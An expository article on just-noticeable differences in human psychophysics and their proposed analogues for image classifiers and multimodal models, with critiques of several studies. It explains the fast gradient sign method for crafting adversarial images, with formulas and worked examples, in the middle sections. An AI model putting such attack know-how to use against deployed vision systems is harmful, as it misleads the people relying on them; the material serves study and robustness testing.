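# Just-noticeable differences for machine vision and the perceptual similarity of adversarial images

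## What are a just-noticeable difference and an adversarial image?

A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer detects at a stated rate. The idea dates from the nineteenth century and belongs to psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates sensations to physical quantities such as light and weight. Engineers who compress photographs use it to judge how much detail they can discard before viewers notice. An adversarial image, a much newer idea, is an image that somebody has altered to make a computer-vision model give a wrong output. People usually still see the original content.

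Just-noticeable differences (JNDs) and adversarial images both involve small changes to a picture. Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) connected the two ideas in *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*. They distort an image gradually until a model's label for it changes, and they treat the distortion at that point as the model's JND. The human threshold is the older idea, and it is less of a fixed number than its name suggests.

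### How a human threshold is measured

Nobody has a sharp threshold for detecting a change. A person who looks at the same faint change twenty times will notice it on some trials and miss it on others. Kalloniatis and Luu, in their introduction to visual psychophysics, attribute this variability mostly to neural noise. Experimenters therefore present changes of several sizes, many times each and in random order, and plot the share of trials on which the observer detects each size. The resulting S-shaped curve is called the psychometric function. If the observer answers yes or no, the curve runs from 0% to 100%, and the usual threshold is the size of change that the observer detects half the time.

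The weakness of yes-no answers is that a cautious person and an eager one can see equally well and still answer differently. Pelli and Bex recommend forced choice for this reason: the observer must pick the altered stimulus from several alternatives, so willingness to say "yes" drops out. In a two-choice trial the observer sees two pictures and has to say which one somebody changed. Blind guessing gets half of these right, which moves the bottom of the curve up to 50%. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the general form:

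$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x)$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the proportion of correct answers for a change of size $x$, $\gamma$ is the guessing rate, $\lambda$ is the rate of careless slips and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With two choices, $\gamma$ is 0.5. If we ignore slips, $\psi$ is then 0.75 at the middle of the curve, where $F$ is 0.5, which is why the conventional criterion is 75% correct. With four choices, the same midpoint is 62.5%. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, explain that at 75% a typical observer has a 50% chance of noticing the difference and guesses correctly on half of the remaining trials.

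The percentage of correct answers used to define a JND is only a convention. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* sets it at about 76% because that simplifies the arithmetic of its statistical model. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (Penconek, 2025) discusses a study of pure tones that used 71%. A lower percentage gives a smaller JND from the same answers.

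Viewing conditions matter more than the choice between 71% and 76%. In *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk (2021) asked 19 observers to find compression damage in 20 images on a 27-inch screen. The observers sat 40 cm or 80 cm away, and the screen's peak brightness was either 220 candelas per square metre (cd/m², the unit of luminance), typical of a computer display, or 10 cd/m², like a dimmed phone. Each observer first adjusted the compression until the copy looked the same as the original, then did 20 to 30 four-choice trials per image. Images needed the highest quality to hide the damage on the bright screen at the short distance, and the lowest on the dim screen at the long distance. Brightness seemed to matter more than distance, but both effects varied in size between images.

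Thresholds also differed between observers, sometimes because they noticed the damage in different parts of the picture rather than because some had keener eyes. In one picture, some spotted it in the sky and others in the trees, the grass or the people. In another, most spotted it in the same large smooth area of sky, and their thresholds were close together. Mikhailiuk and colleagues therefore set their threshold at the quality where no more than 25% of the population would detect the damage, so that it reflected the most attentive viewers rather than the average one.

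Timing also affects what observers notice. Mikhailiuk and colleagues cropped their pictures so that observers could find the damage in a reasonable time, and put a half-second grey blank between compression levels so that nobody could rely on seeing the picture jump. ISO/IEC 29170-2, the international standard for visually lossless compression, deliberately makes the change flicker. Its test alternates the original and the compressed image, often at 8 Hz, beside an unchanging original, and the observer must say which one is still. According to *JPEG AIC2026* (2026), the test works well for deciding whether people can tell two images apart under those conditions, but it gives no scale of how different they look. Its successor, ISO/IEC 29170-3, provides that scale and makes faint damage easier to see by enlarging the images by a factor of two, doubling every pixel difference and flickering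 at 10 Hz. Such a test can reveal a change that nobody would notice in a photo album. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the JND threshold has no universally accepted full definition, and that anyone who reports one should also report the conditions.

### Weber's law

The size of a threshold also depends on how strong the stimulus already is. One extra candle is easier to notice in a dark room than in a ballroom lit by hundreds. Under Weber's law, the threshold is proportional to the stimulus's intensity, so $\mathrm{JND}(X) = kX$, where $X$ is the intensity and $k$, the Weber fraction, is a constant. For visual contrast, Pelli and Bex cite an 1860 review by Gustav Fechner, a founder of psychophysics, that put the threshold at 1% over a wide range of targets and conditions. With $k = 0.01$, a surface of 100 cd/m² has to change by 1 cd/m² before an observer notices the change, and a surface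 of 200 cd/m² has to change by 2 cd/m².

The law fails in dim light, where early experiments on brightness already found a larger fraction, as Penconek recounts. Fechner's generalised form deals with this, at least roughly, by adding a constant:

$$\mathrm{JND}(X) = kX + c$$

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, use the same form and describe the constant as a spontaneous term for weak stimuli. Suppose $k$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.1 cd/m², a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. At 100 cd/m² the JND is 1.1 cd/m², close to the 1 cd/m² it would be without the constant. At 1 cd/m² the JND is 0.11 cd/m², which is 11% of the stimulus, compared with 1% without the constant.

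Image files store grey levels, whole numbers from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, rather than luminance, and a screen turns these into light along a steep curve. Mikhailiuk and colleagues model this curve by raising the stored value to the power 2.2 and adding a little light for the screen's imperfect black. On their 220 cd/m² setting, the step from grey level 128 to 129 takes a pixel from about 48.5 to 49.3 cd/m², a rise of 0.83, while the observer, with the constants above, needs a rise of 0.58. The step from 20 to 21 takes it from 1.03 to 1.12 cd/m², a rise of 0.09, while the observer needs 0.11. So a change of one grey level, applied to a patch big enough to see, would be visible in the mid-grey but invisible in the shadow.

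Real photographs are more complex than a uniform patch, but Weber's law helps explain one of the results above. Dimming a screen reduces a change and its surroundings by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In bright regions, where the constant has little effect, the change therefore stays about as visible. Mikhailiuk and colleagues use the law to explain why the images whose thresholds moved least with brightness were typically those where observers had spotted the damage in bright, smooth areas.

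### Adversarial images and the fast gradient sign method

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines an adversarial image as $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change to each pixel. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that changes the model's output the most while keeping the perturbation's size within a limit, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. The limit is meant to keep the change invisible. Without it, the attacker could trivially change the output, for example by replacing a picture of a robin with one of a bus.

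An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong output the attacker chose beforehand. Making a car detector miss a car would be an untargeted attack, and making it report a car in an empty street would be a targeted one.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, and often builds the adversarial image on a substitute model in the hope that it will also fool the target. White-box access matters here because it lets the attacker compute gradients. Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right answer, by calculating how the loss changes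 with each parameter and adjusting the parameters accordingly. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each pixel.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), needs this calculation only once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $y$ the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every pixel value, positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that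 label.

If four pixels have gradient entries 0.8, −0.02, 0.003 and −1.5, and $\epsilon$ is 4 grey levels, the perturbation is +4, −4, +4, −4. The third pixel changes as much as the fourth, though it hardly affects the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the entries' absolute values, here 4 × 2.323, or about 9.3. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many tiny contributions can add up to a large increase. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that the method works for this reason, because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, for which this approximation is exact.

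The method's main advantage is speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was not designed to find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. A common refinement takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change within $\epsilon$.

### Putting a number on the change

To apply the limit $\epsilon$, an attack has to measure the size of $\delta$. Most attacks use an L-p norm, which depends only on the perturbation's pixel values. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest absolute change. FGSM is an L-infinity method because it changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

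Image engineers more often quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, and compares it with the largest value a pixel can take:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

A higher PSNR means a copy closer to the original. MAX is 255 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 1 when a program divides them by 255, as many do. The figures below show both scales for a perturbation that raises the first of four pixels by 3 grey levels, lowers the third by 4 and leaves the other two unchanged.

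| Measure | 0 to 255 scale | 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 3, 0, −4, 0 | 0.0118, 0, −0.0157, 0 |
| L1 | 7 | 0.0275 |
| L2 | 5 | 0.0196 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 0.0157 |
| MSE | 6.25 | 0.0000961 |
| PSNR | 40.17 dB | 40.17 dB |

Dividing pixel values by 255 shrinks the norms by the same factor but leaves the PSNR unchanged, because MAX shrinks along with the error. The FGSM perturbation of +4, −4, +4, −4 has the same L-infinity norm of 4, but its L1 is 16, its L2 is 8 and its PSNR is 36.09 dB. Two attacks with equal $\epsilon$ can therefore differ considerably in how much they change the image overall. For the same change per value, L2 also grows with image size, while PSNR stays constant because it uses the average squared error. A change of one grey level in all 150,528 values of the colour image above has an L2 of about 388 grey levels and a PSNR of 48.13 dB.

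The same $\epsilon$ represents a different change in grey level depending on the pixel scale, which causes confusion. The best-known FGSM illustration, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 to make GoogLeNet classify a panda as a "gibbon". That $\epsilon$ corresponds to one grey level, because GoogLeNet converts pixels to its own range. On the 0 to 1 scale, where one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, it would be nearly two grey levels.

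The structural similarity index (SSIM) was an attempt to get closer to human judgement. It compares two images, $a$ and $b$, patch by patch, in brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the patches' average values, the $\sigma^2$ terms are their variances, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, which is high when the two patches rise and fall together. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Identical images score 1. Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on the image being perturbed. Adding 3, 0, −4, 0 to a flat patch whose four pixels are all 100 gives an SSIM of 0.904, while adding it to a rough patch with pixels at 40, 180, 90 and 220 gives 0.999, even though every figure in the table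 is the same for both patches.

Busy texture often masks distortion, as Mohammadi and colleagues note, while smooth areas expose it. SSIM at least tends to reflect this difference. Only experiments with people can show how well SSIM and newer measures such as LPIPS, which compares images through a neural network's features, match what people report.

Attackers seldom run such experiments before they choose $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes it as "sufficiently small so as to be undetectable", which is a claim about what observers can detect, and FGSM does not test that. Guo and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier correctly labels a robin with 98.23% confidence but mislabels after an FGSM perturbation with $\epsilon$ = 4/255. They call the change imperceptible to humans, which may well be true on a page at reading distance. But whether people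 notice a change depends on the viewer and the screen as well as the pixels. An $\epsilon$ of 4/255 means only that no pixel changed by more than four grey levels, and it would stay the same if the viewer sat half as far away, turned up the screen's brightness or flickered between the two images.

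## What does it mean for a machine to notice a difference?

In a threshold experiment, the observer says which of two pictures has been altered. An image classifier instead takes one picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, so anyone who wants to measure a just-noticeable difference for it must first decide what will count as noticing.

Researchers have defined noticing for a machine in at least four ways. Akan and colleagues set the threshold at the distortion where the label first becomes wrong. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision*, look for the largest distortion that leaves the label unchanged. Zhao and colleagues do the same for the numbers inside a network instead of the pixels. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, study models that take in text and several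 images together. They ask the models whether two pictures differ.

### The first wrong label

Akan and colleagues start from an image $x$ that a model $M$ labels correctly, so that $M(x) = y$, and add a little noise $n(k)$ at each step $k$:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + n(k), \qquad x(0) = x$$

$K$ is the first step at which the label is wrong. Every image before it keeps the label $y$, and every image from $K$ onwards has a wrong one. The model's JND for that image is then

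$$\mathrm{JND}[M(x)] = |x(0) - x(K)|$$

The bars stand for an element-by-element comparison, so strictly speaking this JND is an image of differences. Comparing models or methods requires a single number, usually the L2 norm of that difference. This number is the label-change threshold.

The definition doesn't specify where the noise comes from. Akan and colleagues derive theirs from the gradient of a cost function, but blur or random speckle would also satisfy the definition, and each would give a different $K$. The definition also assumes that once the label is wrong, it stays wrong. Something like this holds for people, who generally find larger changes easier to see, but a model can stop labelling an image "dog" as distortion grows and later label it "dog" again. Akan and colleagues plot two cases, a dog and a parrot, whose labels change at steps 63 and 70 and do not change back. This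 is expected because their procedure keeps pushing towards the wrong label, so it tells us little about other kinds of distortion, such as gradual blurring. The definition depends little on this assumption, though, because the first wrong label is a usable threshold even if the label later changes back.

### One classifier, many thresholds

It is easiest to see how much the path matters in a classifier with only two inputs. Suppose its score is $3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$, where $b$ is a constant, and it outputs "dog" whenever the score is above zero. A picture with a score of 10 has a margin of 10. A perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ changes the score by $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$, so the label flips if the perturbation lowers the score by at least 10.

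| Direction of the change | Score lost per unit of length | Length at which the label flips |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4), straight against the gradient | 5 | 2 |
| (−1, −1), the FGSM direction | 4.95 | 2.02 |
| (0, −1), second input only | 4 | 2.5 |
| (−1, 0), first input only | 3 | 3.33 |
| (4, −3), at right angles to the gradient | 0 | never |
| (3, 4), along the gradient | −5 | never |

No perturbation shorter than 2 can flip this label. The two effects cancel along (4, −3), since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the score stays at 10 however far the picture moves in that direction. For the same classifier and picture, then, the smallest label-change threshold is 2, while the tolerance threshold, the largest distortion that leaves the output unchanged, has no upper limit. With real images, the tolerance threshold is finite only because pixel values stop at 0 and 255.

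Step size also adds error. Suppose a procedure moves against the gradient in steps of 0.3. After six steps it has moved 1.8 and the score has fallen to 1. The seventh step takes it to 2.1 and the score to −0.5, so the measured threshold is 2.1, 5% above the true value of 2.0. The overshoot can be almost as large as one step, which matters more when the true threshold is only a step or two long.

The gap between designed and random changes also widens as the number of inputs grows beyond two. With $d$ inputs, random noise mostly points in directions that barely affect the score, so it typically moves the score by only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as a gradient perturbation of the same length. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. For a linear classifier on such images, random noise therefore has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest successful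 perturbation to flip the label one time in six. Deep networks are not linear, but the same geometry helps explain how a model can withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a change that nobody would see.

### The largest distortion that leaves the label alone

Engineers who model human vision estimate, for each pixel, how much it can change before people see it. Jin and colleagues want the same estimate for a classifier. They call it the DMV-JND, for deep machine vision, and define it as a limit for each pixel below which no change affects the model's performance. Their starting formula looks for the noise $e$ that minimises

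$$\sum_{n=1}^{4} \mathrm{CE}\big(C_n(x+e),\, C_n(x)\big) + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|e|}$$

The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is small when classifier $C_n$ gives the distorted image the same label as the original. The second term shrinks as the noise grows, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The four classifiers are AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. The reference labels are the classifiers' own predictions on the original images, so if a classifier mislabeled the original, giving the distorted image the same wrong label counts as a success.

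This formula controlled the noise poorly during training, so Jin and colleagues added two terms based on class activation maps, heat maps that mark which regions matter most to a label. One term steers the noise away from the hot regions. The other is lowest when the noise's average size equals a target, one minus the average heat, and it penalizes noise above the target as much as noise proportionally below it. Their network therefore learned to produce the amount of noise that this target prescribes, and the classifiers might have tolerated more.

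The noise that Jin and colleagues added was still large. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained the noise network on 50,000 of them. The distorted images had an average PSNR of 9.56 dB, whereas models of human JNDs allow distortions of about 25 to 35 dB. By the PSNR formula, 9.56 dB corresponds to a typical error of 85 grey levels per pixel value, a third of the full range. The classifiers nevertheless gave the distorted images the same labels as the originals for 100% of the training images and 92.18% of the 10,000 test images. When Jin and colleagues added the same amount of Gaussian noise to the training images instead, agreement fell to about 15.5%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

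An error of that size has an L2 norm of about 18 on the 0 to 1 scale. The average L2 norm of Akan and colleagues' adversarial images on the same dataset was almost 90 times smaller, at 0.21, apparently on the same scale. The results don't conflict, because Akan and colleagues looked for a small change that crosses the boundary, while the other group looked for a large change that never reaches it. The 2 and the "never" in the table above show the same difference.

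On unseen test images, however, about one label in thirteen changed under noise that was supposed to be at the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. A human JND allows for such lapses because it has a stated detection rate, and one could restate this result as a tolerance threshold at 92% agreement. Jin and colleagues instead claim that every change below the DMV-JND is harmless. They concede that they could not get a better test result at this noise level and leave the problem to later work.

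More fundamentally, the added pattern may not be noise at all. The network that generates it sees the picture and the heat map, and is rewarded during training when the classifiers become more confident in the original label. Nothing prevents it from adding evidence for that label. In the two-input classifier, this would be a move along (3, 4), which raises the score from 10 to 20 after 2 units. That move counts as tolerated distortion just as a move along (4, −3) does, even though it strengthens the evidence for "dog" and a move along (4, −3) leaves that evidence unchanged.

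At 9.56 dB, the distorted images are about as far from their originals as a different photograph would be. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the range, so two unrelated photographs from the set typically differ by about 9 dB. In the extreme case, the "noise" could turn one ship into another ship without changing any classifier's label.

Learned noise would outperform Gaussian noise whether it avoided the important regions or encoded the correct class, so comparing the two can't show which it does. A direct test would be to add the noise learned for a ship to a plain grey square and see whether the classifiers label the result "ship". Jin and colleagues report no such test.

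Their evidence that all smaller changes are harmless is also weak. They scaled the learned noise for each training image to 8/9 of its strength, then 7/9, down to 1/9, and found 100% agreement throughout. All eight versions lie on one straight line between the original and the distorted image. A linear classifier would pass this test with any noise that leaves the label unchanged, since a straight line between two points on the same side of a flat boundary never crosses it. For example, the perturbation (40, −30) leaves the score at 10, and so does every scaled-down copy. But (−1.26, −1.68), which is far smaller in both inputs, lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label.

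There are counterexamples on CIFAR-10 itself. Akan and colleagues changed the labels of a VGG classifier with perturbations whose largest change to any pixel value averaged about one grey level, far smaller than an 85-level allowance. A fairer test would keep the size of the learned noise at every pixel and flip its signs at random. If the DMV-JND were a limit for each pixel, the labels would not change.

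### Thresholds for features

Many vision systems now send features from one device or module to another instead of pictures. Features are the arrays of numbers that a network computes from an image partway through, and engineers would like to know how coarsely they can store them. Zhao and colleagues ask for the largest perturbation $\delta$ of the features $f$ that leaves the rest of the network, $h$, performing almost as well as before:

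$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{M}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(P(h(f)) - P(h(f+\delta)) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \rho$$

$\mathcal{M}$ measures the perturbation's size, $P$ is performance on the task, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable drop and $\rho$ is the share of cases in which a larger drop is allowed. Zhao and colleagues call the result FeatJND. Its form is closer to psychophysics than Jin's definition is, because the threshold includes the rate of failure. In practice the constraint is hard to optimise, so they replace it with a trade-off between a large perturbation and a small change in output. They set the weighting by hand, at 50 for classification and 200 for object detection, so the resulting maps don't correspond to any stated $\varepsilon$ or $\rho$.

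For classification, their measure of output change compares all the label probabilities before and after the perturbation. It therefore penalizes extra confidence in the right label, whereas Jin's training rewards it. This removes the most obvious reward for adding evidence, although a perturbation could still add some to offset damage elsewhere.

Networks classified images, detected objects and outlined them better with FeatJND perturbations than with Gaussian noise of the same strength. Zhao and colleagues also scaled their perturbations up as well as down. For most models, performance held steady up to the predicted strength and dropped noticeably beyond it. This again tests only one line per image, but scaling up finds the point on that line where performance starts to drop, which scaling down alone cannot do.

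The most persuasive FeatJND result comes from an experiment with rounding. The experiment used the FeatJND map to decide how coarsely to round the features at each position in the image, and compared this with the same rounding steps shuffled among the positions. At the coarsest setting tested for classification, the Swin-T network reached 65.0% accuracy with the map and 43.9% with the shuffled steps. The larger Swin-B reached 69.9% and 33.4%. The rounding errors weren't trained to favour the right label, so there is no particular reason to expect them to carry evidence for it, and the shuffled control has the same overall noise budget. The map must therefore contain information about where the network tolerates error. This doesn't show that the network would tolerate an error of the same size chosen by an attacker.

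### Asking a model whether two pictures differ

A multimodal model can answer whether it notices a difference between two pictures, and its answer at least has the same form as a human subject's. Chen and colleagues define the model's JND, the LMM-JND, as the smallest change in a stimulus that the model registers. For each reference picture, they prepare increasingly distorted copies, usually at 50 levels. They show the model the original and one copy, ask whether there is a noticeable difference in, for example, contrast, and require a yes or no with an explanation. A separate language model rejects answers whose explanation contradicts the yes or no. The threshold is the first level that gets a valid "yes", provided that the next two levels do too. The copy at that level can then serve as the reference for finding a second threshold.

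Chen and colleagues' dataset, VPA-JND, holds 489,065 altered images made from 21,598 references. About 304,000 have ordinary distortions such as blur, noise or JPEG compression, 175,000 have altered or added content such as masks and watermarks, and 10,000 show a simulated scene after the camera has moved or turned slightly. They tested 20 models (16 open and four proprietary) and 12 people recruited on a campus. The table gives the average first threshold for the people and four of the models. A lower threshold means greater sensitivity. The scale runs to 50, or to 100 for JPEG.

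| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | InternVL2.5-78B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.77 | 2.87 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 | 21.84 | 32.56 |
| Colour saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 | 8.93 | 17.46 | 25.46 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 20.43 | 29.42 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 46.43 | 97.19 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 | 17.48 | 12.83 |
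| Mask | 1.02 | 8.94 | 8.38 | 28.33 | 11.74 |
| QR-code watermark | 1.56 | 14.17 | 10.58 | 14.28 | 11.76 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 | 28.72 | 29.63 |
| Camera angle | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 7.17 | 5.50 |
| Camera distance | 1.83 | 4.83 | 3.67 | 21.33 | 26.33 |

People did better than the models on nearly everything, often by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues report a human average for ordinary distortions 26.2% below that of the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the JPEG scale is twice as long as the others and dominates the average. Without JPEG, the human average is 4.0 and Gemini's is 10.8, which makes the human average 63% lower. The tie on blur is weak evidence that models match people, because both usually detected even level 1, the weakest blur in the set.

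JPEG compression is the exception. GPT-4o's threshold corresponds to a JPEG quality setting of about 60 and the human threshold to about 48, so the model reported damage that people missed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL2.5-78B also beat the human average, and the smaller InternVL2.5-38B narrowly beat it, at 52.09.

People and models did different tasks, however. The people moved a slider until they saw the image flicker, while the models compared two still pictures and answered in words. Flicker makes faint changes easier to see, so it may account for some of the human lead. For the same reason, the difference in method is less likely to explain the JPEG result.

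Asking the models yes-or-no questions brings back the problem that forced choice was meant to solve, because a model that always said "yes" and gave a plausible explanation would score a perfect threshold of 1. The procedure includes no pairs of identical pictures, which would expose such a model. Yes-or-no answers can also be unstable. In a pilot study, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a contrast difference about 75% of the time over the first five levels, yet its contrast threshold in the main study was 36.39.

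The wording of the question also affects the threshold. When Chen and colleagues' question named the type of distortion, the thresholds of four models fell by an average of 38.4% for blur and 68.1% for banding, the visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient. Invalid responses also count as failures to notice a difference. In several of the weaker models, over 80% of responses were invalid, mostly because they were incomplete, and this raised their thresholds regardless of how well they could see.

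Chen and colleagues also tested whether changes below the threshold remain unnoticed when they are combined, which is a harder test than Jin's scaling. They chose pictures with above-average thresholds and applied two distortions at once, each no stronger than the model's average threshold. With brightness and contrast both at the average threshold, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported a difference for 79% of the pictures. With both at three-fifths of that level, it reported a difference for none. The other model was a Gemini, which they call 1.5 Pro in one place and 2.0 Flash in another. It reported a difference for more than half of the pictures even when brightness and contrast were each at one-fifth. Chen and colleagues conclude that models tolerate distortions below an LMM-JND, much as human vision does, but their results support this only partly for Qwen and hardly at all for Gemini.

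All of these models are now old. *OddGridBench* (2026) covers 19 models, including the more recent GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-VL, but uses a different, forced-choice task in which the model has to find the one item in a grid that differs from the rest. Accuracy rose with the size of the difference, as it does for people. Gemini-2.5-Pro found the odd item 49.29% of the time, and 58.40% when the grid had labels, so some of its errors were in stating where the item was. These figures are not thresholds and can't extend the table above, but they suggest that fine visual comparison remained difficult for the newer models.

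### Any change, or a change that matters

Someone who sees that a photograph of a robin has become grainy has noticed a difference, even if they can still recognise the robin. A classifier that still answers "robin" has not noticed a difference under the definitions of Akan and Jin. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a human JND is absolute, because people cannot detect any difference below it, whereas theirs is "a utility-oriented JND that merely does not affect the intended utility". The label-change threshold is also utility-oriented. Its human counterpart would be the amount of distortion at which people stop recognising the robin, which is usually far more than they need to see that the image has changed.

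If a classifier gives the same output every time it sees the same picture, an absolute JND read from its scores instead of its label would, in most directions, be little more than the rounding error of its arithmetic. Such a network has nothing like the neural noise that blurs human judgements. In the two-input example, a move of 0.2 against the gradient lowers the score from 10 to 9, which is enough to tell the two pictures apart, but a move of 0.002 would also be enough. To get an S-shaped psychometric curve from such a model, the experimenter has to add variation from another source.

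*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) tested a model on judging which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. Its 100 "virtual participants" were all the same trained model and differed only in the freshly generated charts they were given, with 400 pairs at each of six baseline correlations. The researchers fitted psychometric curves to the model's answers, as they would for a person. At all six baselines, the model's JNDs fell within or right next to the 95% confidence intervals of human data collected by Harrison and colleagues, and both people and the model made finer distinctions when the correlation was high. These are JNDs in the full psychophysical sense, but only for correlation, which the model had learned to judge. Two charts with the same correlation can differ in every dot, and the task ignores that difference.

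*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar design to simpler stimuli. A multimodal model compares two patches of filtered noise for contrast, or two circles for size. Most trials are close to the point where the model's answer switches. The researchers record the model's numerical scores for both possible answers as well as its choice, so they can track gradual shifts in preference that the choice alone would not show.

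Whether a model reports a change in a picture need not match whether the change affects its other answers. Chen and colleagues compressed the pictures in ordinary visual questions, such as naming a celebrity, and counted how many answers changed. With JPEG at level 46, about where InternVL2.5-78B on average began to report a difference, between 2.5% and 25% of its answers changed, depending on the type of question. None of the answers from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash changed when each model was tested near its own threshold. At level 41, below InternVL2.5-78B's average threshold, 5.3% of its answers about celebrities still changed.

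## What do the total variation and bounded-range penalties do to an image?

The cost that guides the attack by Akan and colleagues includes a term that falls as the model approaches the wrong label and the squared L2 distance, which grows as the image moves away from the original. Two further terms are meant to keep the image looking natural. Total variation (TV) is high when neighbouring pixels differ, and the bounded-range penalty (BR) is above zero when a pixel value falls outside 0 to 255. Both penalties come from work on images of much lower quality than a photograph, and this affects what they do in an attack.

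### Noisy photographs and network visualisations

Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi introduced total variation to image processing in 1992, as a way to remove noise. Among the images that differ from a noisy picture by about the expected amount of noise, their method picks the one with the lowest total variation. For a single row of pixels, that is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours:

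$$\mathrm{TV}_{\mathrm{abs}}(x) = \sum_i |x_{i+1} - x_i|$$

The row 104, 96, 184, 176 is a sharp edge with some noise. Neighbouring values differ by 8, 88 and 8, so the row's absolute TV is 104. Evening out the noise gives 100, 100, 180, 180, which has an absolute TV of 80. The edge stays sharp after the noise is removed, which made the method attractive for photographs.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used TV for a different purpose. They took the features that a network had computed from a photograph and, starting from random noise, searched for an image that would produce the same features. Many images do, including some that look like static, so they added TV and a range penalty to favour the more natural ones. Their version of TV has an adjustable exponent, $\beta$:

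$$\mathrm{TV}_\beta(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \big)^{\beta/2}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the usual TV for images, and with $\beta = 2$ it is the sum of the squared differences. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ left spikes in the reconstructions, because the network samples the image at intervals and the TV penalty determines the pixels in between. Suppose matching the features requires one pixel to be 80 grey levels above a flat background. If horizontal and vertical differences count separately, a lone bright pixel has an absolute TV of 4 × 80, or 320. Raising its four neighbours by 20 increases this to 480, so the spike has a lower absolute TV than the resulting mound. Squared TV falls from 25,600 to 19,200, so under that penalty the mound scores lower. Setting $\beta$ to 2 removed the spikes but left the image looking washed out.

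Mahendran and Vedaldi's range penalty subtracts the image's mean from each pixel value, raises the results to the sixth power and sums them. A pixel halfway to the limit adds only 1/64 as much as a pixel at the limit, so the penalty is weak over most of the range and rises steeply near the ends. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) added a hard limit but kept the soft penalty, because pixels tended to saturate without it.

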